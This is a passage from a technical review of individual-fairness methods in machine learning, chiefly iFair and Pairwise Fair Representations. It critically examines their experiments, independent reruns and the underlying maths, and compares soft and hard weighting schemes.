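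Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair achieves significantly better individual fairness than LFR, with utility on a par or better. On Adult, the AUC doesn't support the claim about utility. iFair's consistency was 0.93, compared with 0.92 for LFR, but its AUC was only 0.65, compared with 0.76. Both methods were 78% accurate, but accuracy is a weak measure on these data because most people earn less than $50,000. When Lahoti and colleagues tuned for consistency alone, models that ranked people barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, were still 76% accurate and had a consistency of 0.99 or more.

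iFair's losses have no term for group fairness, but the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions still shrank on all three datasets. On Adult and the German data, the gap was wider with LFR than with the original records, although parity is one of LFR's goals. The settings here were tuned only for AUC and consistency, so they may have given parity little weight.

On all five datasets, iFair's records also revealed much less about people's protected groups than records with only the protected attribute deleted.

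### Results for ranking

The other two datasets were for ranking. For Xing, Lahoti and colleagues used the 57 job searches that Zehlike and colleagues had collected. For Airbnb, they built 43 searches for homes and guessed each host's gender from their first name. They compared iFair with Zehlike and colleagues' method, FA*IR, which moves candidates of the protected gender up a list wherever there are too few of them according to its test.

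Kendall's tau measures how well a ranking agrees with the order people deserve. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Data | Method | Kendall's tau | Consistency | Protected gender's share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | Original records | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.5% |
| Xing | FA*IR, target share 50% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 38.2% |
| Xing | iFair | 0.57 | 1.00 | 31.1% |
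| Airbnb | Original records | 0.53 | 0.72 | 47.4% |
| Airbnb | FA*IR, target share 50% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 48.6% |
| Airbnb | iFair | 0.45 | 0.80 | 49.1% |

On Xing, a tau of 0.57 means that iFair put about one pair of candidates in five in the wrong order. Lahoti and colleagues defined the deserved order by a weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views, all of which are in the records. A simple model recovers this sum exactly, with or without gender. The candidates therefore seem to have gained little from iFair, since the original ranking already gave equally qualified candidates equal scores. Airbnb is a better test, because its original records don't determine the deserved order as completely. There, iFair raised consistency by 0.08 and lowered tau by the same amount.

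Consistency can't be measured on a ranking, so Lahoti and colleagues measured it on the scores behind the ranking. Consistency is therefore a weak guide to how candidates fare. Halving every score would halve the gaps between similar candidates without changing anyone's rank, including that of the woman ranked 30th for "Brand Strategist".

iFair doesn't promise any group a share of the top ten, and the protected gender's share on Xing fell slightly. An employer that needs such a share can run FA*IR on the scores from iFair's records. When Lahoti and colleagues did this, they could reach whatever share they chose.

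### How far to trust these results

Lahoti and colleagues trained each method three times at every setting, from different random starts, and reported the best run. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of three is on average about 0.017 higher than a typical run. Reporting the best run could account for iFair's lead of 0.01 in consistency over LFR on COMPAS and Adult, but not for its lead of 0.05 over the original records on COMPAS. Repeated runs make little difference for a model trained on the original records, because logistic regression gives nearly the same answer each time. Lahoti and colleagues' later paper reports averages over ten runs.

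The consistency test is also close to what iFair optimises. The test finds each person's ten nearest neighbours using the original records without the protected attributes. The fairness loss preserves distances between the same records, except that it weights the columns using learned weights. A good score on new people shows that the method generalises to them, but not that the distance identifies people who deserve the same treatment.

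iFair needs no regulator to supply a metric because it starts from the distance between people's data columns, but that distance may be a poor measure of how similar they are. Lahoti and colleagues gave each category its own yes-or-no column and rescaled every column to the same variance. A category that applies to one person in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1 before rescaling. Afterwards, a person in that category is at least 10 units away from an otherwise identical person outside it, while a difference of one standard deviation in a numerical attribute counts as 1 unit. In the version of COMPAS used for their later paper, 420 of the 429 columns are categories. Learned column weights can correct for this during training, but two defendants may still count as similar or different largely because of how rare their categories are.

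### Independent reruns

Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2022), in *iFlipper*, ran iFair, LFR and Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), Lahoti and colleagues' later method, as competitors to their own. Their method, iFlipper, changes as few of the past decisions in the training data as it can until similar people mostly have the same one. For each type of model, they tuned every method to the same consistency on Adult and then compared accuracy. In these results, each person's similar people are mainly the 20 nearest neighbours:

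| Type of model | Consistency | iFair | LFR | PFR | iFlipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | 79.7% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 82.0% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 80.5% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

iFair was never more accurate than LFR, which contradicts the 2019 conclusion that it offers a better trade-off. The comparison with the other two methods is less even. iFlipper and PFR can both use the definition of similar people on which the test relies, while iFair and LFR have to work from the columns alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that iFair, LFR and PFR gave erratic results, with different settings often producing much the same accuracy and consistency. A lender that wanted slightly more consistency from iFair couldn't count on getting it by adjusting λ and μ.

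iFair was also very slow. Training took an average of 8.3 hours on COMPAS, compared with 13 minutes for LFR and less than half a second for PFR. On the full Adult training set, it took more than a day, so Zhang and colleagues used a smaller sample. The fairness loss is probably to blame, because it covers every pair of people. There are about 6.8 million pairs among the 3,700 defendants in their COMPAS training data and 368 million among the 27,133 people in Adult.

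Two other reruns looked at ranking. Rus, Yates and de Rijke, in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, applied iFair and LFR to 44 of the Xing searches and to a collection of online biographies covering 28 occupations. They measured individual fairness by comparing two candidates' difference in exposure, which depends on their ranks, with the distance between their records. Neither method changed the score, which stayed at 0.85 on Xing and 0.72 on the biographies.

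*FairDiverse* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit that includes both methods, shows the same pattern on COMPAS. The individual fairness score was 0.86 for iFair, LFR and the untreated ranking model.

These results are better evidence about the score than about iFair. In the study by Rus and colleagues, one setting of FA*IR raised the underrepresented gender's average share of the top ten biographies from 20% to 77%, but the score stayed at 0.72. In *FairDiverse*, iFair raised the share of Black women in the top 100 from 10% to 42%, but the score stayed at 0.86. Because the score didn't change when the rankings changed this much, it can't show whether similar people now get more similar ranks.

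*FairDiverse* also measured how well each method's new records preserve the order of people within their own group, where 1 is the best score. iFair scored 0.55 for the top 100 and 0.30 for the top 300, while LFR scored 1.00 and 0.93. This is a weakness in a method that aims at fairness to individuals, because someone whom iFair moves below a weaker member of their own group has a clear reason to complain. The toolkit ran every method with its default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the difference.

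iFair's effect on gender balance depended on the data. Among the biographies, it raised the underrepresented gender's share in 17 of the 28 occupations and lowered it in seven. On Xing, it raised that share in 14 of the 44 searches, and in 20 it raised the share of the gender that was already overrepresented. Rus and colleagues suggest that this happens when the remaining attributes stand in for gender. The distance then places men near other men and women near other women, and iFair preserves the separation.

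Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) adapt iFair to this problem in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*. Their version, gFair, applies the fairness loss only to pairs of people from different groups, so that similar members of the two groups end up close together. A second loss preserves the distances within each group. They point out that the learned column weights can help reveal stand-ins for gender or race, since an attribute that closely tracks either should ideally get a weight near zero. An employer could check these weights before using the new records.

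## Pairwise Fair Representations: a graph of equally deserving people

iFair takes its distances from people's data columns, so it treats two applicants with identical scores alike even when one had expensive coaching. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, the same three researchers gave up on stating a distance at all. They argue that stating one is very hard, perhaps impossible, and that even an expert who could do it would struggle to write some kinds of knowledge as a formula, such as how citation counts in machine learning compare with those in programming languages. Saying that two particular researchers deserve the same treatment is much easier.

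Their method, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), therefore takes two inputs, the usual table of records and a fairness graph that links pairs of people judged to deserve the same treatment. PFR treats a missing link the same way whether a judge rejected the pair or nobody assessed it. The judgements can cover a small sample of the people in the training data, and new applicants need none, because PFR learns a formula that converts any record into its new representation.

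Lahoti and colleagues expect the judgements to be subjective and noisy, and hope that combining many people's views will help. Lahoti's doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), contains a longer account of the method. In it, Lahoti acknowledges that the method assumes the judges agree with one another.

### Two ways to draw the graph

Asking about pairs directly is the simplest way to build the graph, but sorting people into classes takes less work. Suppose a recruiter sorts 30 candidates into strong, possible and weak, with ten in each class. Linking everyone within a class produces 135 links from 30 judgements, whereas asking about every pair would take 435 questions. However, sorting treats everyone in a class as equally deserving. A candidate who only just made "possible" is linked to the best of that class but not to the best of "weak".

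This works when the judge can compare everyone on the same terms. Lahoti and colleagues worry that judges who compare people across groups, such as Black and white defendants, may be misled by widespread bias even if they mean well. For such cases they propose ranking each group separately, cutting each ranking into k equal parts, and linking people who are in the same part of different groups. Each woman in the top tenth of women is then linked to every man in the top tenth of men. With 500 women, 500 men and ten parts, each person has 50 links and the graph has 25,000. Two women in the same tenth are not linked to each other, but both are linked to the same 50 men.

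The idea resembles the meritocratic fairness of Kearns, Roth and Wu. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) summarises their rule as preferring a person from one group to a person from another only if the first has a higher percentile rank within their own group. Ranking within groups avoids direct comparisons between groups but leaves biases within each group in place. If recruiters undervalue mothers, mothers will rank too low among women, and the graph will link them to less qualified men.

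A person's links also depend on who else is in the sample. A defendant at the 70th percentile in one county might be at the 50th in another. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* likewise warns that its graph-based score can change with the reference population, even if the model's prediction for that person stays the same.

### Turning the graph into new records

PFR also builds a graph from the records themselves, so that the new records keep some of the original information. It links two people if either is among the other's p nearest neighbours, leaving out the protected attributes, and gives the link a weight of

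exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / t)

This formula is called the heat kernel. The user chooses t, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. When t is 1, neighbours 0.5 apart get a weight of 0.78 and neighbours 2 apart get 0.02. In the fairness graph, every link has a weight of 1.

Writing zᵢ for person i's new record, Wˣ for the neighbour weights and Wᶠ for the fairness links, PFR minimises

(1 − γ) Σᵢⱼ Wˣᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σᵢⱼ Wᶠᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

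Both terms of the loss increase when linked people end up far apart. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the fairness graph counts. The loss only penalises breaking the constraints in this graph, although Lahoti and colleagues describe each link as a constraint that the algorithm has to satisfy.

iFair tries to preserve the distance between every pair of people, whereas PFR looks only at neighbours. Nothing in its loss discourages it from moving two very different people close together. This gives it more freedom to merge groups whose records look different, but it also means that the loss would be zero if everyone had the same new record, so the method needs some way of ruling that out.

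The minimum has an exact solution if each new value is a weighted sum of the original columns. Take a single new column, in which person i has the value zᵢ. For a graph with weights W, the loss is

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² = 2 (Σᵢ Dᵢᵢ zᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ) = 2 zᵀLz

where Dᵢᵢ is the total weight of person i's links and L = D − W is a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Now let X be the table of records, with one column for each person, and let v be the list of weights on the attributes, so that z = Xᵀv. Substituting this for both graphs, and dropping the factor of 2, leaves

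vᵀMv, where M = X((1 − γ)Lˣ + γLᶠ)Xᵀ

Without a constraint, the best v would be all zeros, so PFR requires v to have length 1. For a symmetric matrix such as M, the length-1 vector that minimizes vᵀMv is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the loss equals that eigenvalue. To get several new columns, PFR also takes the eigenvectors with the next-smallest eigenvalues.

M has one row per attribute (429 for COMPAS), regardless of the number of people. Finding its eigenvectors takes a single standard calculation, which helps explain why PFR trained in under half a second in the iFlipper reruns while iFair took hours.

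### Four applicants and one number each

Suppose four applicants to a graduate school each have an academic score and a supplementary score, which covers things like essays and admissions tests. Two of them, Ben and Dev, had coaching that raised each of their supplementary scores by 2 but didn't make them more able.

| Applicant | Coached | Academic | Supplementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | no | 1 | 0 |
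| Ben | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Cleo | no | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | yes | 0 | 2 |

A school that added the two scores would put Dev (2) ahead of Ada (1), although Ada is the stronger student. In the records, each applicant's nearest neighbour is the one with the same supplementary score, so neighbour links, each with a weight of 1, join Ada to Cleo and Ben to Dev. An expert who ranks coached and uncoached applicants separately puts Ada and Ben at the top of their groups and Cleo and Dev at the bottom, so fairness links join Ada to Ben and Cleo to Dev.

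Each link contributes to M according to how its two people differ. The neighbour links join people who differ by 1 in academic score and in nothing else, so together they contribute 2(1 − γ) to the academic entry. The fairness links join people who differ by 2 in supplementary score, so they contribute 2 × 2² × γ, or 8γ, to the supplementary entry. The other entries are zero:

M = diag(2(1 − γ), 8γ)

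The eigenvectors are the two original columns, and PFR keeps the one with the smaller entry. If the school wants a single number for each applicant, PFR gives it the supplementary score when γ is below 0.2 and the academic score when γ is above 0.2, because the academic entry, 2(1 − γ), equals the supplementary entry, 8γ, at 0.2.

| | Entry for academic | Entry for supplementary | Column kept | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
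|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | supplementary | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | academic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When γ is 0.5, Ada and Ben have identical new records, and so do Cleo and Dev. Any model that uses only these records has to treat the two people in each pair alike.

The fairness gain comes entirely from dropping a column. If the school asked for two new columns, PFR would keep both scores, the distances between applicants would not change, and a model could still reward coaching. The number of columns to keep is therefore a fairness setting, just as γ is.

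The threshold of 0.2 also depends on the units. If the school doubled the scale of the supplementary scores, so that coaching added 4, everyone's nearest neighbour would stay the same, but the supplementary entry would be 32γ and PFR would drop the column at any γ above about 0.06. The balance between the two graphs depends on how many links each has, so setting γ to 0.5 doesn't give them equal influence. Two groups of 500 people, each cut into ten parts, have 25,000 fairness links, but a graph of each person's ten nearest neighbours has at most 10,000 links, with weights of at most 1.

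If the records include a column for coaching, with 1 for Ben and Dev and 0 for Ada and Cleo, PFR can remove the coaching bonus exactly by forming the combination "supplementary minus 2 × coached". In this example the result is 0 for all four applicants, so it incurs no penalty under either graph. Its eigenvalue is therefore zero, and PFR always picks it first. A school that asked for one new column would get identical records for all four applicants. If it asked for two, with γ above 1/6, it would get the corrected supplementary score and the academic score.

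Lahoti and colleagues include a condition meant to stop everyone landing on the same point. They first state it for the new records, but the eigenvector calculation applies it to the weights v, where it only prevents the weights from all being zero. The problem can easily arise in real data, because when a table gives each value of a category its own yes-or-no column, those columns add up to 1 for everyone, and their sum doesn't distinguish anybody. A user has to keep enough new columns to include some that do distinguish people.

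### The links in the three experiments

The 2019 experiments used one artificial dataset and two real ones, and each had a different source of links:

| Data | Records | Columns | Positive cases, unprotected group | Positive cases, protected group | Source of the fairness links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial admissions | 1,000 | 203 | 51% | 48% | a simulated judge |
| Crime and Communities | 1,993 | 142 | 35% | 86% | residents' star ratings |
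| COMPAS | 8,803 | 429 | 41% | 55% | a vendor's risk scores |

The artificial data are the ones with inflated scores for one group, on which iFair had failed to place deserving applicants close together. The researchers also ran a three-column version to plot the results. They drew 5,538 of the 360,000 possible pairs among the 600 training applicants and judged each pair with a "fairness oracle" made up of two logistic regression models, one for each group. Two applicants counted as similar if their predicted chances fell in the same quantile.

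In the Crime and Communities dataset, the "individuals" are American communities, and the task is to predict which are violent. The protected group is communities without a white majority. Lahoti and colleagues collected one-to-five-star ratings of crime and safety for about 1,500 communities, posted by current and past residents on the website Niche. They averaged each community's ratings and linked communities in the same class. The ratings are real human judgements, but the residents were describing where they lived, not saying which places deserve equal treatment. The researchers add that the graph may favour African-American neighbourhoods, because residents tend to view their own neighbourhood's safety positively.

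For COMPAS, the researchers used the scores from 1 to 10 that the COMPAS tool had already given the defendants. They sorted Black defendants and all others separately by score, then linked people in the same quantile. The paper's abstract lists COMPAS as one of two real datasets with human judgements, although nobody made any new judgements for it. Later in 2019, Lahoti and Gummadi helped collect human judgements for COMPAS in a study of former jurors by Wang and colleagues.

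Lahoti and colleagues justify the separate sorting partly by saying that COMPAS scores are within-group scores that were never meant for comparisons between groups. But according to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, an agency chooses whether to score people against offenders in the community, in jail, in prison or all of these combined, and there are separate norms for men and women. The FAQ's answer about these groups doesn't mention race. If that is the full list, a score of 7 means the same for a Black man and a white man scored against the same population. The researchers could then have linked defendants with equal scores regardless of race, but they made the ranks relative to race by sorting each racial group separately.

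### Results

The researchers compared PFR with the original records without the protected attribute, with iFair and LFR, and with a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that adjusts a finished model's decisions to equalise error rates between groups. They fed each set of records into a logistic regression, tuned every method by cross-validation and reported averages over ten runs.

Lahoti et al. measured consistency twice, once over links between neighbours in the records and once over the fairness links. In both cases, the score is 1 minus the weighted average difference between the predictions for linked people.

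On the artificial data, PFR had by far the highest AUC, above even that of the original records. In the three-column version, it also had the best consistency on the fairness links. With 203 columns, LFR had higher consistency than PFR, but only because it accepted almost everybody, and its AUC was about 0.55. Lahoti and colleagues rightly dismiss that result.

Lahoti et al. say PFR's gain in AUC is expected because the links agree with the true outcomes in these data. The comparison left each applicant's group out of the original records. With that information, an ordinary logistic regression could also have done very well, since the true rule adds two scores and applies a different threshold to each group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that good links can correct for inflated scores, but it doesn't show that an employer needs a graph to do so.

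On Crime and Communities, PFR was the only method that raised consistency on the fairness links, but it lowered AUC and consistency between neighbours in the records. The residents' ratings and the census-style data evidently differ on which communities are alike, and the researchers leave the user to decide which to rely on.

On COMPAS, PFR did about as well as iFair and LFR on AUC and on the fairness links, which doesn't fit the researchers' overall conclusion that PFR was consistently best on individual fairness by a substantial margin. Its advantage on COMPAS was in group fairness, where it came close to equal error rates and equal rates of positive predictions for the two groups. It matched the method that Hardt and colleagues designed to equalise errors.

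The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by giving the other methods the same judgements as extra data columns, such as a community's star rating or a defendant's rank within their own race. But these columns are blank for new people, so a model that learns to rely on them in training loses that information when it is applied. The extra columns may therefore have done more harm than good. PFR handles the missing information better because it uses the judgements only to choose its formula and doesn't need them for new people.

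Raising γ increased consistency on the fairness links in all three datasets, including for people who weren't in the training data. On the two real datasets, the AUC rose for the protected group and fell slightly for the other group, and the overall AUC fell by a few points. On the artificial data, the AUC rose for both groups.

### How many judgements it takes

On the artificial data, 600 judged pairs, one per applicant and 0.17% of all possible pairs, were enough for a consistency of 90% and an AUC of 95%, close to the best results.

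Crime and Communities needed more ratings. With ratings for a tenth of the communities in the training data, consistency on the fairness links was 59%, compared with 68% with all the ratings, and it took 30% to 40% of them to get close to the full result. The AUC barely changed. A link needs a rating at both ends, so a tenth of the ratings produces only about a hundredth of the links, and the drop in consistency is small compared with the loss of links. But if about half of the predictions are positive, random yes-or-no decisions would score around 50%, so cutting the ratings to a tenth halves PFR's advantage over chance, from 18 points to 9.

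On COMPAS, consistency stayed within a few points of its best value even with very few ranks. This is less impressive because PFR had gained little over the other methods on that dataset.

The ratings and scores in these tests had already been combined into one value per community or defendant, so the tests show what happens when judgements are scarce but not when judges disagree. Lahoti and colleagues expect that without consensus, PFR would lose its advantage and do no better or worse than other methods. Consensus may be hard to find, since the students in Jung and colleagues' study differed widely in how many pairs of defendants they wanted treated alike.

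### Does the graph build in group parity?

PFR achieves strong group fairness, which Lahoti's thesis calls remarkable because the method was not designed for it. For COMPAS, though, half of that result follows from how the researchers built the graph.

Suppose PFR worked perfectly, so that any two people joined by a fairness link had identical new records. With ten quantiles, the top tenth of Black defendants would have the same record as the top tenth of other defendants, and so on down the ranking. The model would therefore make the same prediction for corresponding tenths, and the two groups would have the same rate of positive predictions, which is statistical parity.

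Statisticians deliberately use the same step, ranking people within their own group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives the most accurate predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains that, for a single score, such a rule finds a person's within-group rank and returns the adjusted value for that rank. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 within every group, so a decision that depends only on rank can't favour any group.

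The researchers acknowledge making what they call an implicit anti-subordination assumption, that people at the same rank in their own groups are alike "irrespective of their true risk". In the COMPAS data, 55% of Black defendants and 41% of the others were arrested again. Someone who attributes the gap to heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods has a reason to link equal ranks. Someone who thinks it reflects a real difference in risk would link equal scores instead, and PFR would then have no built-in tendency towards parity. So parity here results mostly from a moral choice the researchers made before training. The experiment shows that a formula using only people's recorded attributes can apply that choice to new defendants without using their ranks.

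The quantile links don't guarantee equal error rates. When groups have different shares of positive cases, a useful model can't exactly equalise both its error rates and its rates of positive predictions, though it can come close if the shares are similar. Suppose a model flags 60% of the defendants who will be arrested again and 30% of those who won't, whatever their race. Because re-arrest rates differ between the groups, it flags about 42% of one group and 46% of the other.

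The same arithmetic makes the Crime and Communities results harder to interpret, since 35% of mostly white communities count as violent, compared with 86% of the others. Lahoti and colleagues again report nearly equal error rates and nearly equal rates of positive predictions across the two groups. If a model catches 80% of violent communities in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it flags 41% of the mostly white communities and 72% of the others. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 40%, it flags 47% and 57%. With groups this different, a model can come close to equality on both measures only if it is bad at telling violent communities from safe ones, at least at the cut-off used.

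The links for Crime and Communities came from star ratings, not ranks within groups, so they didn't guarantee parity. But if residents everywhere tend to think their own area is fairly safe, both kinds of community will have a similar mix of ratings, and the links will still move the results towards parity.

### Spreading a few links through a population

If two people have no link in the fairness graph, the graph does nothing to bring their representations closer, even if a judge would have linked them. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) try to fill in the missing links. They work with data that already form a network, such as papers that cite one another, and assume that somebody has identified only a few similar pairs, 20 to 50 in their experiments. One of the networks, Coauthor, has 18,333 members and so about 168 million possible pairs.

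FairExpand alternates between two steps, 15 times in all:

1. It trains a graph neural network, a model that classifies each member of the network using its own features and those of the members it has links to. The training adds a penalty of the same form as PFR's fairness loss, the sum of squared distances between the representations of known similar pairs.
2. Another model looks at the new representations and guesses which further pairs are similar. FairExpand adds ten pairs to the list, eight that the model thinks most likely and two chosen at random.

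FairExpand adds random pairs because the guessing model otherwise adds links almost entirely among members that already have one. With the random pairs, at least 40% of the members in the final similarity graph were new to it. But each random link treats two arbitrary members as if they deserved the same result, which matters more when the members are people than when they are papers. Over 15 rounds, FairExpand can add about 30 random links to a list that began with 20 to 50 real ones.

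The experiments compared FairExpand with PFR and with a plain network with no fairness penalty. F1 measures how well each method classified members it hadn't trained on. Bias is the fairness penalty computed over similar pairs among those members, so lower is better.

| Data | F1, plain | F1, PFR | F1, FairExpand | Bias, plain | Bias, PFR | Bias, FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 32,624 | 21 | 2,780 |
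| Amazon | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 62,277 | 33 | 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 10,506 | 26 | 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 2,094 | 1.7 | 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 360 | 0.0 | 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 111 | 0.0 | 77 |

PFR almost eliminated the bias but made classification much worse on five of the six datasets. A bias of zero with an F1 of 0.24 is what one would expect if nearly everyone had the same representation, which PFR's condition on the weights does not rule out. On Flickr, PFR beat FairExpand on both bias and F1.

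The comparison put PFR at a disadvantage. PFR ignores the links between papers or products, which help a great deal in classifying them, and Salganik and colleagues ran it with the settings its designers had published for other data. The bias score depends on the scale of the representations. Halving every number in them cuts the bias to a quarter without changing which items are close to each other, so PFR's tiny scores may partly reflect the small numbers in its representations.

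As in most experiments with PFR, no person judged who was similar. Salganik and colleagues computed similarity from the members' own features, kept the pairs above a threshold and drew the starting pairs from these at random. The guessing model could therefore do well by recovering the similarity formula from data it already had. To check this, they used half of the features to define similarity and the other half to train the models. FairExpand still cut the bias on Coauthor from 27,114 to 4,023, but on Citeseer only from 101 to 92. A human judge's reasons for linking two people may not be in the data, as when a recruiter knows that citations mean less in one field than in another. A model that guesses links from the features would then have little information to use.

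## Soft weights compared with hard groups

iFair gives each person a share in several prototypes, whereas PFR's fairness graph either links two people or doesn't. It is tempting to call iFair soft and PFR hard and leave it there, but "soft" and "hard" can refer to any of three choices that a designer makes separately:

- Similarity can be a distance or a yes-or-no judgement.
- Membership can be soft, so that a person belongs partly to several groups, or hard, so that she belongs wholly to one.
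- A fairness requirement can be a constraint or only a penalty.

The word "hard" adds to the confusion, because Dwork and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition a "hard constraint" even though it uses distances and involves no groups.

Clustering sorts people into groups with similar records. In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) require every cluster to contain enough members of each protected group.

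| Method | Similarity | Membership | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | distance | no groups | constraint |
| iFair | distance | soft, in learned prototypes | penalty |
| PFR | linked or not linked | no groups, though the links often come from hard classes | penalty |
| Cluster quotas | same protected group or not | hard clusters | constraint |

The linear program and iFair both start from distances, but only the linear program protects every pair, because it uses a constraint. Cluster quotas are also constraints, but they protect no pair because they only count the members of each group. Any two of these methods differ in more than one choice, so comparing them can't show what soft membership contributes. The one-column example used for iFair can show this, because it keeps everything except membership fixed.

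### How sharp a soft boundary can be

The example had prototypes at 0 and 1 and records at 0, 0.49, 0.51 and 1. Assigning each person wholly to the nearest prototype cuts the line at 0.5, so the new records are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two people in the middle were 0.02 apart and are now 1 apart. The people at 0 and 0.49 were 0.49 apart and now have the same record.

Softmax can come as close to this cut as a designer likes. Suppose she divides every distance by a number τ before applying it. A smaller τ makes the weights sharper, and as τ shrinks towards 0 they turn into the hard cut. iFair has no such setting, which is the same as fixing τ at 1. For a record x between the two prototypes, the weight on the prototype at 1 is

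1 / (1 + e^(−(2x − 1)/τ))

This curve is steepest at x = 0.5, where its slope is 1/(2τ). Suppose a lender uses the weight as the applicant's chance of a loan and the regulator's metric is the plain difference between records. The Lipschitz condition then requires a slope of at most 1, so τ must be at least 0.5.

| τ | Chance at 0 | Chance at 0.49 | Chance at 0.51 | Chance at 1 | Steepest slope | Condition holds |
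|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.881 | 1 | yes, just |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 5 | no |
| Hard cut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | unlimited | no |

The limit of 0.5 also holds for more than two prototypes. The ratio between the weights on any two prototypes changes by a factor of at most e^(2d/τ) between people who are d apart, by the same argument used for iFair's softmax weights. The total variation distance between their weights is therefore at most d/(2τ).

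Softer weights are less useful to the lender because they separate strong applicants from weak ones less. At τ = 1 the strongest applicant's chance is only 46 percentage points above the weakest one's, although the metric allows 100. Even at τ = 0.5 the difference is 76 points. The simplest rule, which sets each applicant's chance equal to their record, also satisfies the condition and gives every pair the full difference the metric allows. Softmax is convenient to train, but this rule makes better use of a known metric.

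iFair's column weights do the same job as τ. With a single column, the distance to a prototype is √α times the difference in that column, so a column weight of 4 has the same effect as a τ of 0.5, and a weight of 100 the same effect as a τ of 0.1. Training picks these weights, so nobody decides how sharp the boundaries are. An auditor who measured people with iFair's own learned distance wouldn't notice the sharpening, because a larger α stretches that distance too. By that yardstick, two people's prototype weights never differ by more than half the distance between them. The problem appears only against a metric that somebody fixed beforehand. iFair's fairness loss does little to prevent it, because few pairs sit just on either side of a boundary.

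Weights that can vary continuously may bunch together in practice. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a model alongside a second network, which raises the weight of training examples in regions where the model makes many mistakes. These weights set how much each example counts in training and don't assign anyone to a group. Even so, they gathered in two clusters, near 1 and near 4, much as if the network had sorted people into an ordinary class and a priority class.

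### From chances to yes or no

Even with soft weights, a lender that approves everyone who scores above 0.5 gives opposite decisions to similar applicants on either side of that cut-off, whatever τ is, as with iFair's records. The single random threshold that Wu and colleagues studied makes the position of the cut-off unpredictable, but the number of approvals then varies widely from one draw to the next.

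Wu and colleagues also built a compromise from hard groups. They use locality-sensitive hashing, which randomly sorts people into buckets so that the chance of two people landing in different buckets equals the distance between them. Each bucket gets its own random threshold. In the earlier loan example, applicants A and B are 0.1 apart and have approval chances of 0.3 and 0.2. They share a bucket 90% of the time, and then get different answers with probability 0.1. The other 10% of the time, they have separate thresholds and get different answers with probability 0.38. Overall, they get different answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 10% under one shared threshold and 38% when everyone has their own.

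Dividing applicants into buckets, each with its own threshold, makes the number of approvals steadier. If every applicant has a 50% chance, a single shared threshold approves everybody or nobody. With 100 equally full buckets, the approval rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

In the worst case, the bucket method raises the chance that two people get different answers to one and a half times what the metric allows, plus a small rounding error. For pairs of people within 0.05 of each other, Wu and colleagues calculate that at least three draws in four produce a fixed rule that gives the same answer to at least 76% of the pairs. The same kind of calculation for one shared threshold gives 85%.

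The method doesn't require knowing how the original classifier was trained, and the buckets can depend on different columns from the ones the classifier uses. It does require a metric for which such a hashing scheme exists. Only functions that satisfy the triangle inequality can have one, and not all of them do. If the lender draws its buckets and thresholds once and keeps them, the rule is fixed, and up to 24% of close pairs may get opposite answers every time they apply.

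### Soft weighting in the original framework

Dwork and colleagues' own framework already contains a form of soft weighting, the exponential mechanism, which they took from differential privacy. The data owner doesn't show person x to the vendor. It draws a stand-in y from the population with probability

e^(−d(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−d(x, y)) over everybody who could be drawn. This is iFair's softmax with every person as a prototype and the regulator's metric in place of a learned distance. Unlike iFair, it gives the vendor one randomly drawn person instead of a weighted average, so the guarantee survives whatever the vendor does afterwards.

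Dwork and colleagues state that the mechanism satisfies the ratio version of the Lipschitz condition with distance d. The correct limit is twice that. Take three people at 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Person | Chance of drawing 0 | Chance of drawing 0.5 | Chance of drawing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 50.7% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| At 0.5 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% |

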